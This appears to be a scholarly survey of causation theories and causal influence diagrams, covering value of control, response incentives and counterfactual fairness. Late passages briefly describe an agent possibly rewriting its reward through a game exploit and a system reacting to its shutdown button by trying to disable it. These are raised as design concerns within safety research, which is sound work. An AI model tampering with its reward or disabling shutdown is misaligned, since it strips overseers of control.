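Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price reply that causal relations depend on intrinsic, non-causal features of a situation. Seismologists can manipulate artificial models of the plates, and if the real plates resemble the models in the relevant features, we can infer that the same causal relation holds. Woodward objects that a small model may omit processes that matter only at full scale. A model is a good guide only if the same causes operate in it, so the resemblance has to be causal.

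Price points out that Woodward also needs to extend causal claims to places where no one will ever intervene, such as the inside of the sun. Whether non-causal similarities or some general principle of inference supports the extension, an agency theorist can appeal to the same support. This is a good reply for Price, who no longer tries to reduce causation to anything else. It doesn't work for Menzies and Price's original proposal, because they promised to describe the similarities in non-causal terms and Woodward did not.

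Woodward's theory also has difficulty with interventions that nature doesn't allow. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any process that moved the moon might also affect the tides directly, in which case it wouldn't be an intervention. He thinks it is enough that we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did.

### Dependence on human capacities

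The agency theory may also seem to imply that there were no causes before there were people. Menzies and Price again compare causation to colour, arguing that sunsets were red before anyone could see them because we apply our present standard to the past. They add that agents with different powers would still recognise the same causal relations, and that only beings unable to act would lack the concept of causation.

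Price has since changed his mind about this. He imagines agents in a region of the universe where the thermodynamic direction of time is the reverse of ours. They would deliberate about what we call the past and take what we call effects to be causes. He compares "cause" to "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on which side of the border the speaker comes from.

In a less exotic example, a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. We don't say that a stranger in a distant city caused the death by failing to bring some, although doing so would have saved the patient. Woodward accepts that such judgements depend on what people treat as a serious possibility, and that this adds a small subjective element to his own theory. Price attributes them to a difference in what we hold fixed, and thinks the same sort of difference separates us from the time-reversed agents.

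*Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018) criticises Price's theory as an account of how people use causal language. It argues that the link with agency can't explain all the conditions under which people make causal claims, especially claims about single events, such as the claim that one man's smoking caused his cancer.

### Fernandes's deliberative account

Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, also starts from deliberation, but she makes a claim about causal relations as well as the concept of causation. On her account, events of type A cause events of type B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry because her deciding to take it in order to stay dry would be good evidence that she will.

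Fernandes wants to explain why anyone should care about causes when fundamental physics doesn't mention them. The laws of motion relate the whole state of a system at one time to its whole state at another. To predict where one billiard ball will go, we need the positions and velocities of all the balls on the table, and the laws don't single out any one collision as the cause. She answers that causal relations are the ones that direct us to good decisions. She argues that Woodward can't say this because he explains control and causation in the same terms. In a passage that Price quotes, however, Woodward says that one attraction of his theory is that it shows what a notion of causation is for.

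Fernandes's model of deliberation has two requirements: the agent's beliefs must leave open what she will decide, and her decision must settle what she will do. The first is much like Levi's weak thesis. Fernandes also uses deliberation to explain why causes come before effects. Because deliberation comes before the decision, it undermines the evidence that the decision would otherwise provide about the past.

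A woman might abstain from smoking in order not to have the gene. In the invented population, only about 8% of non-smokers carry it, compared with 20% overall, so abstaining looks like evidence that she lacks it. On Fernandes's account, abstaining would count as a cause of lacking the gene unless proper deliberation removed this evidence. Deliberation plausibly does so where the tickle defence works. But if the gene biases how the woman weighs her reasons, Fernandes would have to classify the deliberation as improper, and would need a way to do so that doesn't rely on knowing what causes what.

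### Fixed sets and unresponsiveness

Decision analysts have a more exact version of the idea that choice comes first. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define causation using three notions from Leonard Savage's decision theory:

- an act, which the agent can choose;
- a consequence, which is anything that may happen to her;
- a state of the world, which determines the consequence of each act.

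They explain why, unlike Pearl, they don't start with interventions. Suppose someone gives a man a large sum of stolen money and tells him it is stolen. Whether this is an intervention on his wealth alone depends on whether the theft itself affects his happiness, so we must already know some causal facts to recognise an intervention.

For a decision about smoking, with cancer as the only consequence of interest, there are four possible states:

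| State of the world | Cancer if she continues? | Cancer if she quits? | Probability in the smoking gene story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking harms her | Yes | No | 0 |
| She stays healthy either way | No | No | 0.86 |
| She falls ill either way | Yes | Yes | 0.14 |
| Smoking protects her | No | Yes | 0 |

With c consequences and a acts, there are at most cᵃ states to distinguish. The agent can't observe the state directly, because if she quits, she won't know for certain what would have happened had she continued.

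A variable is *unresponsive* to a set of decisions D if the agent believes that, in every possible state, it has the same value whatever she decides. In their first paper on the subject, Heckerman and Shachter call the set of all such variables the *fixed set*, F(D). If the agent thinks that smoking might harm her, cancer is responsive to her decision. In the smoking gene story, the two states in which her decision matters have probability zero, so cancer is in the fixed set. Before she chooses, she can in principle observe only variables in the fixed set, since the values of the others may depend on what she does.

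Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a variable is unresponsive to the decisions, it is also probabilistically independent of them. The converse is false, because winning a bet on a fair coin is responsive to the choice of heads or tails but has the same probability either way. Unresponsiveness is stronger than independence because it requires that the decisions make no difference in any state, not just that the differences cancel out on average.

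Heckerman and Shachter prove this by noting that an unresponsive variable has the same value for all acts in a given state, so the decision maker can learn about it by observing the state but not by observing the act. This assumes that her act isn't evidence about the state. They think this independence follows from her inability to affect the state, but an evidential decision theorist would deny that and cite the smoking gene or Death in Damascus.

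The assumption also limits the theorem's use. Heckerman and Shachter use it in reverse, inferring from a dependence between smoking and cancer that cancer is responsive to smoking. Somebody who applied this argument to the population's rates, 0.243 and 0.085, would wrongly conclude that smoking causes cancer, because those rates aren't the kind of probabilities the theorem concerns. It concerns the agent's probabilities given each decision, with no distribution over the decisions themselves.

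In the umbrella problem, the theorem holds for the rule the owner chooses, but not for whether she takes the umbrella once she follows the forecast. Heckerman and Shachter avoid this complication by setting aside information links and what the agent observes before deciding.

### Limited unresponsiveness

To say that one chance variable causes another, they need a conditional version of the idea. Write X[S, D] for the value that X takes in state S if the agent performs act D. A set of variables X is unresponsive to the decisions *in states limited by* Y if, for every possible state S and every pair of acts D₁ and D₂,

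Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂]

In other words, if her choice doesn't change Y, it doesn't change X either. When Y is empty, this condition reduces to plain unresponsiveness. The first paper writes the condition as membership in a conditional fixed set, F(D | Y).

Their main example is a doctor who decides whether to recommend a drug. The patient is in one of 16 possible states, each specifying whether he would take the drug and whether he would recover under either decision. He may follow the recommendation, do the opposite, always take the drug, or never take it. In four of the states, the recommendation changes whether he recovers without changing whether he takes the drug. If the doctor considers those four impossible, recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the drug.

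Even so, recovery can depend on the recommendation *given* that the patient takes the drug. Suppose that half of all patients take it only when the doctor recommends it, and recover only if they take it. The rest always take it and never recover. Among patients who take the drug, the recovery rate is 50% with the recommendation and 0% without it, because the recommendation changes who takes it. The first paper claimed that membership in a conditional fixed set implies conditional independence. Its sequel, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter 2013, originally from 1995), rejects this claim and suggests that a gene might affect both how patients respond to recommendations and how they respond to treatment.

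### Causes relative to a set of decisions

A set of variables C *causes* x with respect to the decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no proper subset of C meets this condition. C may contain decisions, chance variables or both, but not x itself. Only chance variables can have causes, because the agent controls the decisions. If x is unresponsive to D, the empty set satisfies the definition, so x has no causes with respect to D.

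In the doctor's problem, taking the drug causes recovery with respect to the recommendation. The recommendation by itself is also a cause of recovery, so causes aren't unique. In rare cases, two variables can cause each other. For example, if the person betting on the coin wins exactly when her bet matches the toss, matching causes winning and winning causes matching. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, so that a matching bet can still lose, only matching remains a cause.

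Heckerman and Shachter use the example of gene therapy to show how causes depend on the decisions available. They imagine that retroviral therapy could one day alter a person's genotype. The next table lists one set of causes for each case and includes the smoking gene story for comparison.

| What the agent believes | Decisions available | Causes of genotype | Causes of lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
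| Smoking and genotype both affect cancer | Smoking | None | Smoking |
| Smoking and genotype both affect cancer | Smoking and gene therapy | Gene therapy | Smoking and genotype together |
| Only genotype affects cancer | Smoking | None | None |
| Only genotype affects cancer | Smoking and gene therapy | Gene therapy | Genotype |

The third row is strange because everyone who tells the smoking gene story says that the gene causes cancer, but it isn't a cause with respect to a decision about smoking. Heckerman and Shachter admit that this may seem unappealing, but reply that the decisions don't have to be feasible. Anyone who wants to call the gene a cause can imagine a treatment that changes it, as long as they specify the treatment.

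They think this precision is an advantage. Someone might believe that altering a person's chromosomes at conception would change the risk of breast cancer, but that an operation at birth to change the person's sex would not. On that view, gender causes breast cancer with respect to the first decision but not the second. The direction of causation can also depend on the decision. In a cylinder of gas with a movable top, placing weights on the top sets the pressure, so pressure causes volume, whereas fixing the top in position sets the volume, so volume causes pressure. This is much like Price's claim that causation depends on the agent's situation, except that the dependence is part of the definition and no one has to imagine time running backwards.

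The gene therapy example suggests that we could also handle earthquakes by imagining a decision that moves continental plates. But we would have to specify what else that decision would change, and Woodward can argue that this information is causal. He could make the same point about the whole definition, which assumes that the agent already knows, for each state, what would happen if she chose differently. Heckerman and Shachter say that decision makers are comfortable answering such questions. If so, the definition explains how one chance variable can cause another in terms of the effects of decisions, which they don't claim to explain. The first paper replaces the question of what causality is with what people use it for.

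### What a modeller can take as given

Someone who builds a diagram from decisions never has to mention the probability of an act. She lists her options, asks what would differ if she chose otherwise, and draws arrows to match. Her arrows mean nothing without the decisions, so she doesn't have to justify leaving those nodes without a distribution. The method is also economical. As Heckerman and Shachter point out, she needn't find a causal explanation for every correlation, only for those that matter to her decisions. They call an influence diagram causal if every variable is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by its parents. The umbrella owner could reverse the arrow between weather and forecast and still have a causal diagram in this sense, since her umbrella affects neither. (Some of the incentive concepts discussed later require more than this.)

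The decision-maker can't use such a diagram to prove that her choices are independent of everything she can't affect, because she already assumed this when she treated her acts as carrying no information about the state of the world. If the smoker doubts whether her choice is independent of her genes, she can't use the definition to check.

A modeller who follows Woodward has more to establish. Her arrows represent facts that hold regardless of who is deciding, and they stay the same when new options become available. But she must then treat a decision as an event with causes, so she needs evidence to justify leaving out the arrow from gene to smoking. In return, she might discover if the omission is wrong, for instance by testing whether people's deliberate choices to smoke correlate with the gene.

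Economic theorists have recently tried to recover causal beliefs from preferences, as Savage did with probabilities. Schenone's *Causality* (2018, revised 2020) defines what it means for someone to act as if the relation between two variables were causal. He gives axioms that a person's preferences satisfy exactly when a unique acyclic graph represents those preferences. The graph must match the conditional independencies in the person's beliefs, and its arrows must run from cause to effect. In *Subjective Causality* (2024), Halpern and Piermont start with preferences over interventions. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability distribution over external factors and a utility function such that the person prefers one intervention to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

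They describe Schenone's approach as statistical, because he defines causality by a lack of conditional independence. In the coin bet, if the model leaves out the coin, a purely statistical test would find no causal relation between the bet and the result, but someone choosing between interventions can still believe there is one.

These results answer some of the doubts about whether subjective causal claims have definite content, since an observer could in principle infer the claims from a person's choices. But they don't justify treating a choice as an intervention. Halpern and Piermont start with a decision maker who ranks interventions, so their theorem shows what she thinks would follow from setting a variable, not whether her own deliberation sets it by intervention.

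A modeller who takes decisions as primitive also has to connect them with data about other people. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, makes this the central problem of causal inference, which he redescribes as "assisted decision-making". He asks when and how someone facing a decision can use external data, mostly from passive observation, to help make it. The smoker can leave her own node without a distribution, but the 1,000 people in the records had probabilities of smoking that depended on the gene. She needs an assumption about how her situation relates to theirs before she applies their cancer rates to herself.

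## Value of control

Solving an influence diagram turns a decision node into a chance node, because the agent's policy gives the node a distribution. The *value of control* of a chance node is how much expected utility the agent could gain from the opposite change, in which the node loses its distribution and the agent chooses a new one. For the woman in the smoking gene story who values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100, the best option is worth −4 when evaluated with the do-operator. If she could ensure that she didn't carry the gene, smoking would be worth 10 − 5 = 5, so control of the gene is worth 9 to her.

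Shachter and Heckerman imagine a wizard who sells control of one variable, and they define the value of that control as the most the agent should pay for it. This price equals the difference between the decision problem's value with and without the wizard if the agent maximises expected money or has an exponential utility function. With other attitudes to risk, the price can also depend on the agent's wealth.

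### Fixing a variable, choosing its mechanism and hearing good news

Shachter and Heckerman compare three measures for an uncertain variable x:

- the *value of do* is what the agent should pay to fix x at the best possible value, by an atomic intervention;
- the *value of control* is what it should pay to choose how x depends on its parents;
- the *value of revelation* is how much better off the agent is on learning that x has taken its best value, when nobody has interfered with it.

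The definition of control uses a *mapping variable*, whose possible values are all the functions from the parents of x to x. The umbrella owner's forecast has two possible values, and so does its only parent, the weather, so there are four functions: always right, always wrong, always "rain" and always "dry". Normally the function is random (always right with probability 0.8, always wrong with probability 0.2), but under control the agent chooses it. The number of functions grows exponentially with the number of values the parents can take, so ten kinds of weather and ten possible forecasts would give ten billion functions.

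Ronald Howard suggested revelation for cases where an atomic intervention is cumbersome or implausible to imagine. Revelation is an odd thing to price, since nobody can buy news on the condition that it will be good. It also makes sense only for variables that the agent's decisions don't affect, because the news arrives before the agent decides.

The umbrella owner's best policy is worth 78.8. The next table shows how much each kind of power or news would add.

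| | Weather | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of do | 100 − 78.8 = 21.2 | 70 − 78.8 = −8.8 |
| Value of control | 100 − 78.8 = 21.2 | 88 − 78.8 = 9.2 |
| Value of revelation | 100 − 78.8 = 21.2 | 90.3 − 78.8 = 11.5 |

If she can make every day dry, she leaves the umbrella at home and gets 100. Because the weather has no parents, a more complex mechanism would have no variables to respond to, and learning that it will stay dry is as good as making it stay dry.

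Fixing the forecast makes her worse off, because a forecast that always predicts dry weather carries no information and leaves her with the 70 she would get without one. If she can leave the forecast alone, the option to fix it is worthless. If she can't, avoiding it is worth 8.8 to her. Shachter and Heckerman discuss a similar case, in which a firm chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand. They note that setting the forecast to "highest demand" doesn't improve profit, and conclude that its value of do is zero. But their definition compares the best fixed value with leaving the variable idle, so, read literally, it allows a negative value. Zero is correct only if "idle" counts as one of the options.

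If she controls the forecast, she can make it perfect. She then takes the umbrella on rainy days and leaves it on dry ones, which is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88. A forecast that was always wrong would be equally good, since she could do the opposite of what it suggested. The gain of 9.2 is also the value of learning the weather itself before deciding, which Shachter and Heckerman call the value of clairvoyance. They say that the value of control equals the value of clairvoyance whenever the forecast has as many possible values as the thing it predicts. One can also compute the value of clairvoyance from revelations. Learning that it will stay dry raises her expected utility by 21.2 and learning that it will rain lowers it by 18.8, so the expected gain is 0.7 × 21.2 − 0.3 × 18.8 = 9.2.

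The forecast's value of revelation is even higher, although she has gained no control over anything. On days with a dry forecast she can expect 90.3, mostly because those days tend to be dry.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) observe in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that the value of do can never exceed the value of control, because a constant is one of the functions an agent could choose under control. The value of revelation can exceed the value of control, because it depends on what the variable is evidence of.

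### When the three values agree

Fixing x and learning x are worth the same if the expected outcome given x does not depend on whether x arose by itself or through an intervention. Fixing x and controlling x are worth the same if, once x is known, its parents provide no further information about the outcome. The best value of x is then the same whatever values its parents take, so a mechanism that responds to them has no advantage over a constant.

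Shachter and Heckerman prove that in a causal model all three values are equal if x has no parents, or if its parents are related to the agent's utility only through x. In one of their examples, exposure to a disease leads to infection, and infection affects health. The three values are equal for infection because exposure affects health only through infection. In another example, a product's quality affects both its sales and, separately, the firm's profit. The values are equal for quality, which has no parents, but may all differ for sales, because high sales are evidence of high quality unless they have been forced up.

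Their income tax example shows most sharply how deciding a variable's value differs from learning it. A person's tax depends on her income, and her disposable income depends on both. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she will earn 100 with probability 0.9 and pay 20 in tax, or lose her job with probability 0.1, earn nothing and pay nothing. Her expected disposable income is 72. If she could decide to pay no tax, it would rise to 90, so control over her tax is worth 18. But if she *learned* that she would pay no tax, she would know that she had lost her job, and her expected disposable income would fall to 0. The best news she could get about her tax is that it will be 20, which would raise her expected disposable income to 80.

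Control means choosing the tax for each level of income, for example by setting the tax rate. Shachter and Heckerman describe all three values as different in this example, but the values of do and control can differ only if the best tax varies with income. A taxpayer who wants only to maximise her disposable income does best by paying nothing at either income level, so control is worth 18 to her, the same as do. The best tax would vary for a finance minister who wants revenue but doesn't want to tax people who have lost their jobs.

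### Choosing a policy and a mechanism together

Everitt and colleagues restate the idea for structural causal influence models with one decision. A variable X other than the decision has *positive value of control* if

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

Here U is the total utility, g is a soft intervention on X (a new function of X's parents and its noise term), and U_g is the utility when g replaces the old function. Shachter and Heckerman's wizard offers the same choice, except that g can also use random noise. The noise doesn't help an agent who can already choose the best function.

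The maximum on the right is over pairs of a policy and a mechanism. If the umbrella owner made every day dry but kept following her forecast, she would still carry an umbrella on the 20% of days with a false warning of rain, and get 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. Control of the weather would then appear to be worth 13.2. Its value under the definition is 21.2 because she can also change her policy. The right-hand side can never be smaller than the left, since g may be the function X already has.

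This version of the question is only whether control has any value, and it can sometimes be answered from the graph without any numbers. Control of X can help only if a directed path leads from X to a utility node. Such a path is not sufficient, however, because some paths run through observations that the agent has no use for.

### Observations an agent can ignore

Suppose the umbrella owner hears the forecast on the radio, and then hears a colleague repeat it, not always accurately. The colleague knows nothing about the weather except what the radio said. The diagram has an arrow from forecast to colleague and an information link from colleague to umbrella, so a directed path runs from colleague to umbrella to satisfaction. But the owner has already heard the original forecast, so has no reason to listen to the colleague.

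The general test for such cases is *d-separation*, a way to read independence off a graph. List every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set Z of known variables *blocks* a path if the path contains

- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle node B is in Z; or
- a collider A → B ← C such that neither B nor any descendant of B is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. Colliders follow the opposite rule from chains and forks because knowing a common effect can make its causes dependent. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, so if we know the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

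An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and all the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision, and *requisite* otherwise. The colleague's report is nonrequisite because the decision blocks the path from colleague to umbrella to satisfaction, and the forecast blocks every other path between the colleague and satisfaction. The forecast is requisite because the path from forecast to weather to satisfaction stays open.

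Removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent loses nothing by this, because every model with one decision has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. One can construct such a policy from any optimal policy by picking one possible setting of the nonrequisite observations and always acting as if it had occurred. For example, the umbrella owner could act every day as though her colleague had said "rain", and consult only the radio.

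Several links can safely be removed at once because the definition uses only the graph. If d-separation shows that each of several observations is useless given the rest, then all of them together are useless too. If two instruments both show the exact weather, each is redundant for somebody who can read the other, but she still needs one of them. The graph doesn't show that the instruments are exact, so each remains connected to satisfaction through the weather and counts as requisite.

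### The graphical criterion

By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, a diagram with one decision admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. *Admits* means that at least one model with this graph has the property. In the umbrella diagram, weather and forecast both meet the criterion. The colleague's report does not, because the reduction removed the first link on its only path to satisfaction.

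To show that control is worthless when there is no such path, the proof goes as follows.

1. Let g be any new mechanism for X. Changing the mechanism doesn't change the graph, so the new model also has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations.
2. Under that policy, X can affect utility only along directed paths in the minimal reduction, and there are none. Putting back X's old mechanism therefore leaves expected utility unchanged.
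3. So the agent could have attained the same expected utility without g, by adopting this policy in the original model.

The argument depends on the model having no function for the decision node. Because of this, changing X and then adding the policy gives the same SCM as adding the policy and then changing X.

The other direction requires a model in which control has positive value. This is easy to build if the path from X to utility avoids the decision. Let X be 0, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let every other variable be 0. Setting X to 1 then raises utility by 1.

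If the path goes through the decision, control has to help by improving the agent's information. In the umbrella graph, let the weather be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the options be +1, 0 and −1, and let utility be the product of the weather and the option chosen. The forecast is always 0, so the agent's expected utility is 0 whatever she chooses. If she can choose the forecast's mechanism, she makes the forecast copy the weather, picks the matching option and gets a utility of 1. For more complicated graphs, Everitt and colleagues use a series of hidden variables with values +1 and −1. Some observations show only whether two neighbouring signs are the same, and the agent multiplies the observed values to recover the sign she needs.

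The two constructions correspond to two reasons for wanting control, which the 2019 paper illustrates with a fitness tracker. To improve a user's fitness, a machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake based on their step count. More physical activity would improve fitness directly. Better tracker firmware would improve the recommendation by making the step count more accurate. Controlling a noisy estimate of walking distance, computed from the step count alone, has no value, for the same reason as with the colleague's report.

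The value of controlling a variable also differs from the value of observing it. In an extension of the example, the system already knows which firmware the tracker runs, so learning about the tracker's designer would add nothing, but a better designer would have produced a better tracker. Dirty gym clothes, by contrast, are useful to observe because they are evidence of exercise that the tracker may have missed, but dirtying them some other way would not improve anyone's fitness.

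### What a path in the graph establishes

If the minimal reduction has no path from X to utility, control of X has no value in any model with that graph. A path shows only that control of X is valuable in some of these models. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their criterion can therefore overestimate incentives. They suggested adapting Meek's 1995 theorem that almost all probability distributions make two variables dependent if the graph allows it.

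The umbrella example suggests that, for value of control, exceptions to what the graph indicates needn't be rare coincidences. Suppose the umbrella is so embarrassing that taking it is worth −10 in any weather. The decision-maker will then leave it at home whatever the forecast, so even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to her. The same holds if taking the umbrella has any other negative value, and for every probability of rain. Such exceptions occur whenever one option is clearly better than the rest.

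The result also depends on drawing the arrows in the causal direction, even among variables that the decision can't affect. Suppose the umbrella owner reverses the arrow between weather and forecast, which Heckerman and Shachter's definition of a causal diagram allows. The forecast then has no parents, and the weather depends on it. Making the forecast dry would appear to make the weather dry about 90% of the time, and control of the forecast would appear to be worth 11.5, which is actually the forecast's value of revelation. Everitt and colleagues give similar examples and therefore require every arrow to be causal. Shachter and Heckerman avoid the error by adding a decision node for each intervention they want to value, so the diagram has to be causal with respect to those decisions too.

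The analysis also assumes that the agent evaluates its own act as an intervention. The 2019 paper says that its incentive concepts make sense only for agents that reason causally. If the smoker instead conditions on her choice, her best option is to abstain, which is worth about −8.5. Control of the gene still raises this to 5, so she should pay the wizard about 13.5 instead of 9. He would remove both a risk of cancer and her reason for giving up the pleasure of smoking.

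### Wanting control without having it

Positive value of control shows how an agent would use a power that it may not have. The umbrella owner can't make the day dry, and the smoker can't remove her gene by deciding whether to smoke. *Agent Incentives* describes an algorithm that recommends posts to a user to get clicks. Every node in the diagram except the decision admits positive value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the algorithm can't affect because she held them before it showed her anything.

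Terminology has made this easy to overlook. The 2019 paper called positive value of control an *intervention incentive*. It avoided "control incentive" because an incentive to control something ought to predict behaviour, and so should apply only to variables the agent can influence. We may wish that gravity were weaker, for example, but we can do little about it. "Intervention" instead suggests a change from outside the model. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticised even this name as too strong. By the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring this about. *Agent Incentives* returned to the older name, "value of control", and added a separate concept for variables that the agent can affect.

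Value of control is still useful as a warning when the diagram may be incomplete. The designer of a game-playing system might draw no arrow from the system's moves to the program that computes its reward. But in 2014 somebody showed that the right sequence of inputs can make *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code, and Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite its reward this way. If control of a variable would be valuable, the designer has a reason to check whether the system's decisions can affect it, even if the diagram has no such arrow.

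A designer can sometimes remove the arrow. The 2019 paper considers a question-answering system that receives a reward for correct answers. People read the answers and act on them, so a forecast that a company will go bankrupt may frighten its investors and come true. Controlling the state of the world would be valuable to the system, and its answers give it a way to do so. Stuart Armstrong's proposed *counterfactual oracle* uses a biased coin so that the system never has both a reward at stake and a way to influence the world. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is 0 whatever happens, so the system gains nothing by influencing the world. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and sets the reward. Control would still be valuable in this case, but the answer has no effect on the world.

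## Response incentives and instrumental control incentives

Value of control is a poor predictor of what an agent will do, because the agent may be unable to get the control it would like. Everitt and colleagues add two concepts about the agent's actual decision. A *response incentive* on a variable exists if changes in the variable would change an optimal agent's decision. An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exists if the decision affects the agent's utility through that variable.

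In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Attendance affects the results, and the number of graduate students in her class affects attendance. She knows this number, so she can take it into account. She can't allow for illness, because she doesn't know in advance who will be ill, and she has no reason to consider the reviews of her latest paper, although she has read them. Of these three variables, only the number of graduate students can have a response incentive. Attendance and the test results can both have an instrumental control incentive, because her decision can change attendance and thereby the results. Illness, the number of graduate students and the reviews can't, because her decision doesn't affect them.

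### When a decision responds to a variable

Suppose the agent has a policy π, so that the model is an ordinary SCM. Let D(ε) be the decision when the noise terms have the values ε, and let D_x(ε) be the decision in the same setting of the noise after do(X = x). The policy *responds* to X if

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some value x and some setting ε

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

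In the umbrella problem, the optimal policy is to follow the forecast. On the example day, the noise terms make the weather dry and the forecast right. The next table keeps these noise terms and changes other parts of the model.

| | Weather | Forecast | Umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal policy | Dry | Dry | Leave |
| Optimal policy, do(weather = rain) | Rain | Rain | Take |
| Optimal policy, do(forecast = rain) | Dry | Rain | Take |
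| do(umbrella = leave) | Dry | Dry | Leave |
| do(umbrella = leave), do(weather = rain) | Rain | Rain | Leave |

The weather and the forecast both have a response incentive. The umbrella owner doesn't see the weather before she decides, but a change in the weather changes the forecast, which changes her choice.

The last two rows model her choice as a hard intervention. The constant "leave" replaces her policy, so D_x(ε) is "leave" for every x and every ε. A hard intervention would make any decision in any diagram constant in this way, so if choosing always meant fixing a value, no variable could have a response incentive. The definition makes sense only if the agent has adopted a rule and something else then changes X while the rule stays in place.

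A response incentive describes an agent that doesn't know about the change, so it keeps its old policy. With value of control, the agent instead picks a new policy together with the new mechanism. If a wizard secretly made every day rainy, the umbrella owner would keep following her forecast and get wet on the 20% of days when it was wrong. If she knew about the wizard, she would ignore the forecast and take the umbrella every day.

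The requirement that *every* optimal policy respond excludes ties. Suppose taking the umbrella were worth about 36.8 instead of 60, so that after a rain forecast it was worth exactly as much as leaving the umbrella at home. Following the forecast would still be optimal, but so would leaving the umbrella at home every day. Since the second policy doesn't respond to anything, neither the weather nor the forecast would have a response incentive.

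Comparing D_x(ε) with D(ε) also requires functions for the variables upstream of the decision, because we have to know what the forecast would have been on the same day if it had rained. An older model, the Howard canonical form, supports such counterfactuals only for variables downstream of decisions. Everitt and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for using a SCIM.

### The criterion for response incentives

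A diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction (the diagram without the information links that d-separation shows to be useless) has a directed path from X to the decision.

If the minimal reduction has no such path, X can't affect any of the requisite observations. Some optimal policy uses only those observations, so it doesn't respond to X, and one such policy is enough to rule out the incentive.

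To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues use hidden signs, much as in their proof for value of control. In the simplest case, the agent observes the sign multiplied by X, and X is normally 1, so the agent can match the sign every time. After do(X = 0), the observation is always 0. If the intervention left the decision unchanged in every setting of the noise, the decision would still match the sign every time, but an agent that sees only zeros can't do that. So every optimal policy responds to X.

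Designers sometimes want a response incentive, such as an incentive for an AI system to respond to its shutdown button. But the definition requires only that pressing the button change the decision, so a system that reacted by trying to disable the button would also satisfy it.

### Predicting grades

In other cases, a response incentive is a reason for concern. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Race affects which school students attend, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grades, but gender affects none of these.

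High school is a requisite observation because it is connected to accuracy through education and grade. Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the link from high school to the prediction and drops the link from gender. A path remains from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor and race is not.

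In an invented example, students from a good school average a grade of 80 and students from a weak school 60, and the most accurate policy is to predict these averages. There are two racial groups of equal size. Each student has a noise term that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Students in the first group attend the good school if their number is 8 or lower, and students in the second group if it is 4 or lower.

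A student in the second group who attends the weak school, and for whom the model predicts 60, must have a number from 5 to 10. In the first group, she would have attended the good school if her number were from 5 to 8. So the probability that the model would have predicted 80 for her if her race had been different is 4/6, or about 0.67.

This violates *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

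P^π(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P^π(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every pair of values a and a′ of the attribute, and every set of observations o that can occur together with a. To calculate the left side, use o and a to update the probabilities of the noise terms, then apply do(A = a′), and then work out the decision. For this student and a prediction of 80, the left side is 0.67 and the right side is 0.

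Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The difficulty in the proof is that fairness concerns only the probabilities of predictions, and a policy can respond to the attribute in particular settings of the noise without changing those probabilities. Suppose a policy tosses a coin and predicts 80 on heads and 60 on tails for one school, and the reverse for the other. Changing a student's school doesn't change the chance of either prediction, so the policy is fair, but it does change the prediction for a given toss. If such a policy were optimal, both predictions would have to be equally good for every student, so always predicting 60 would also be optimal. The proof uses this kind of replacement to turn any fair optimal policy into an optimal policy that doesn't respond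 to the attribute.

Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be unfair only toward attributes upstream of it. Checking only for upstream attributes flags both race and gender, because a badly trained predictor could respond to either. But the response incentive criterion flags only race, because unfairness toward one gender would not improve the predictor's performance.

### Two ways to repair the predictor

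The most direct repair is to withhold the applicant's school. This leaves no path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive on race disappears. With the invented numbers, the predictor then does best by giving everyone the overall average of 72.

That repair makes race more informative. *Value of information* is the gain in attainable utility from observing a variable before deciding. In the original diagram, race has none, because the predictor already knows the school. Once the school is hidden, race has positive value of information, because the first group averages 76 and the second 68. If another part of the application revealed an applicant's race, the predictor would use it, and the unfairness would return. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking value of information to find such problems early, but this can't replace checking for a response incentive, since each diagram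 in this example has exactly one of the two.

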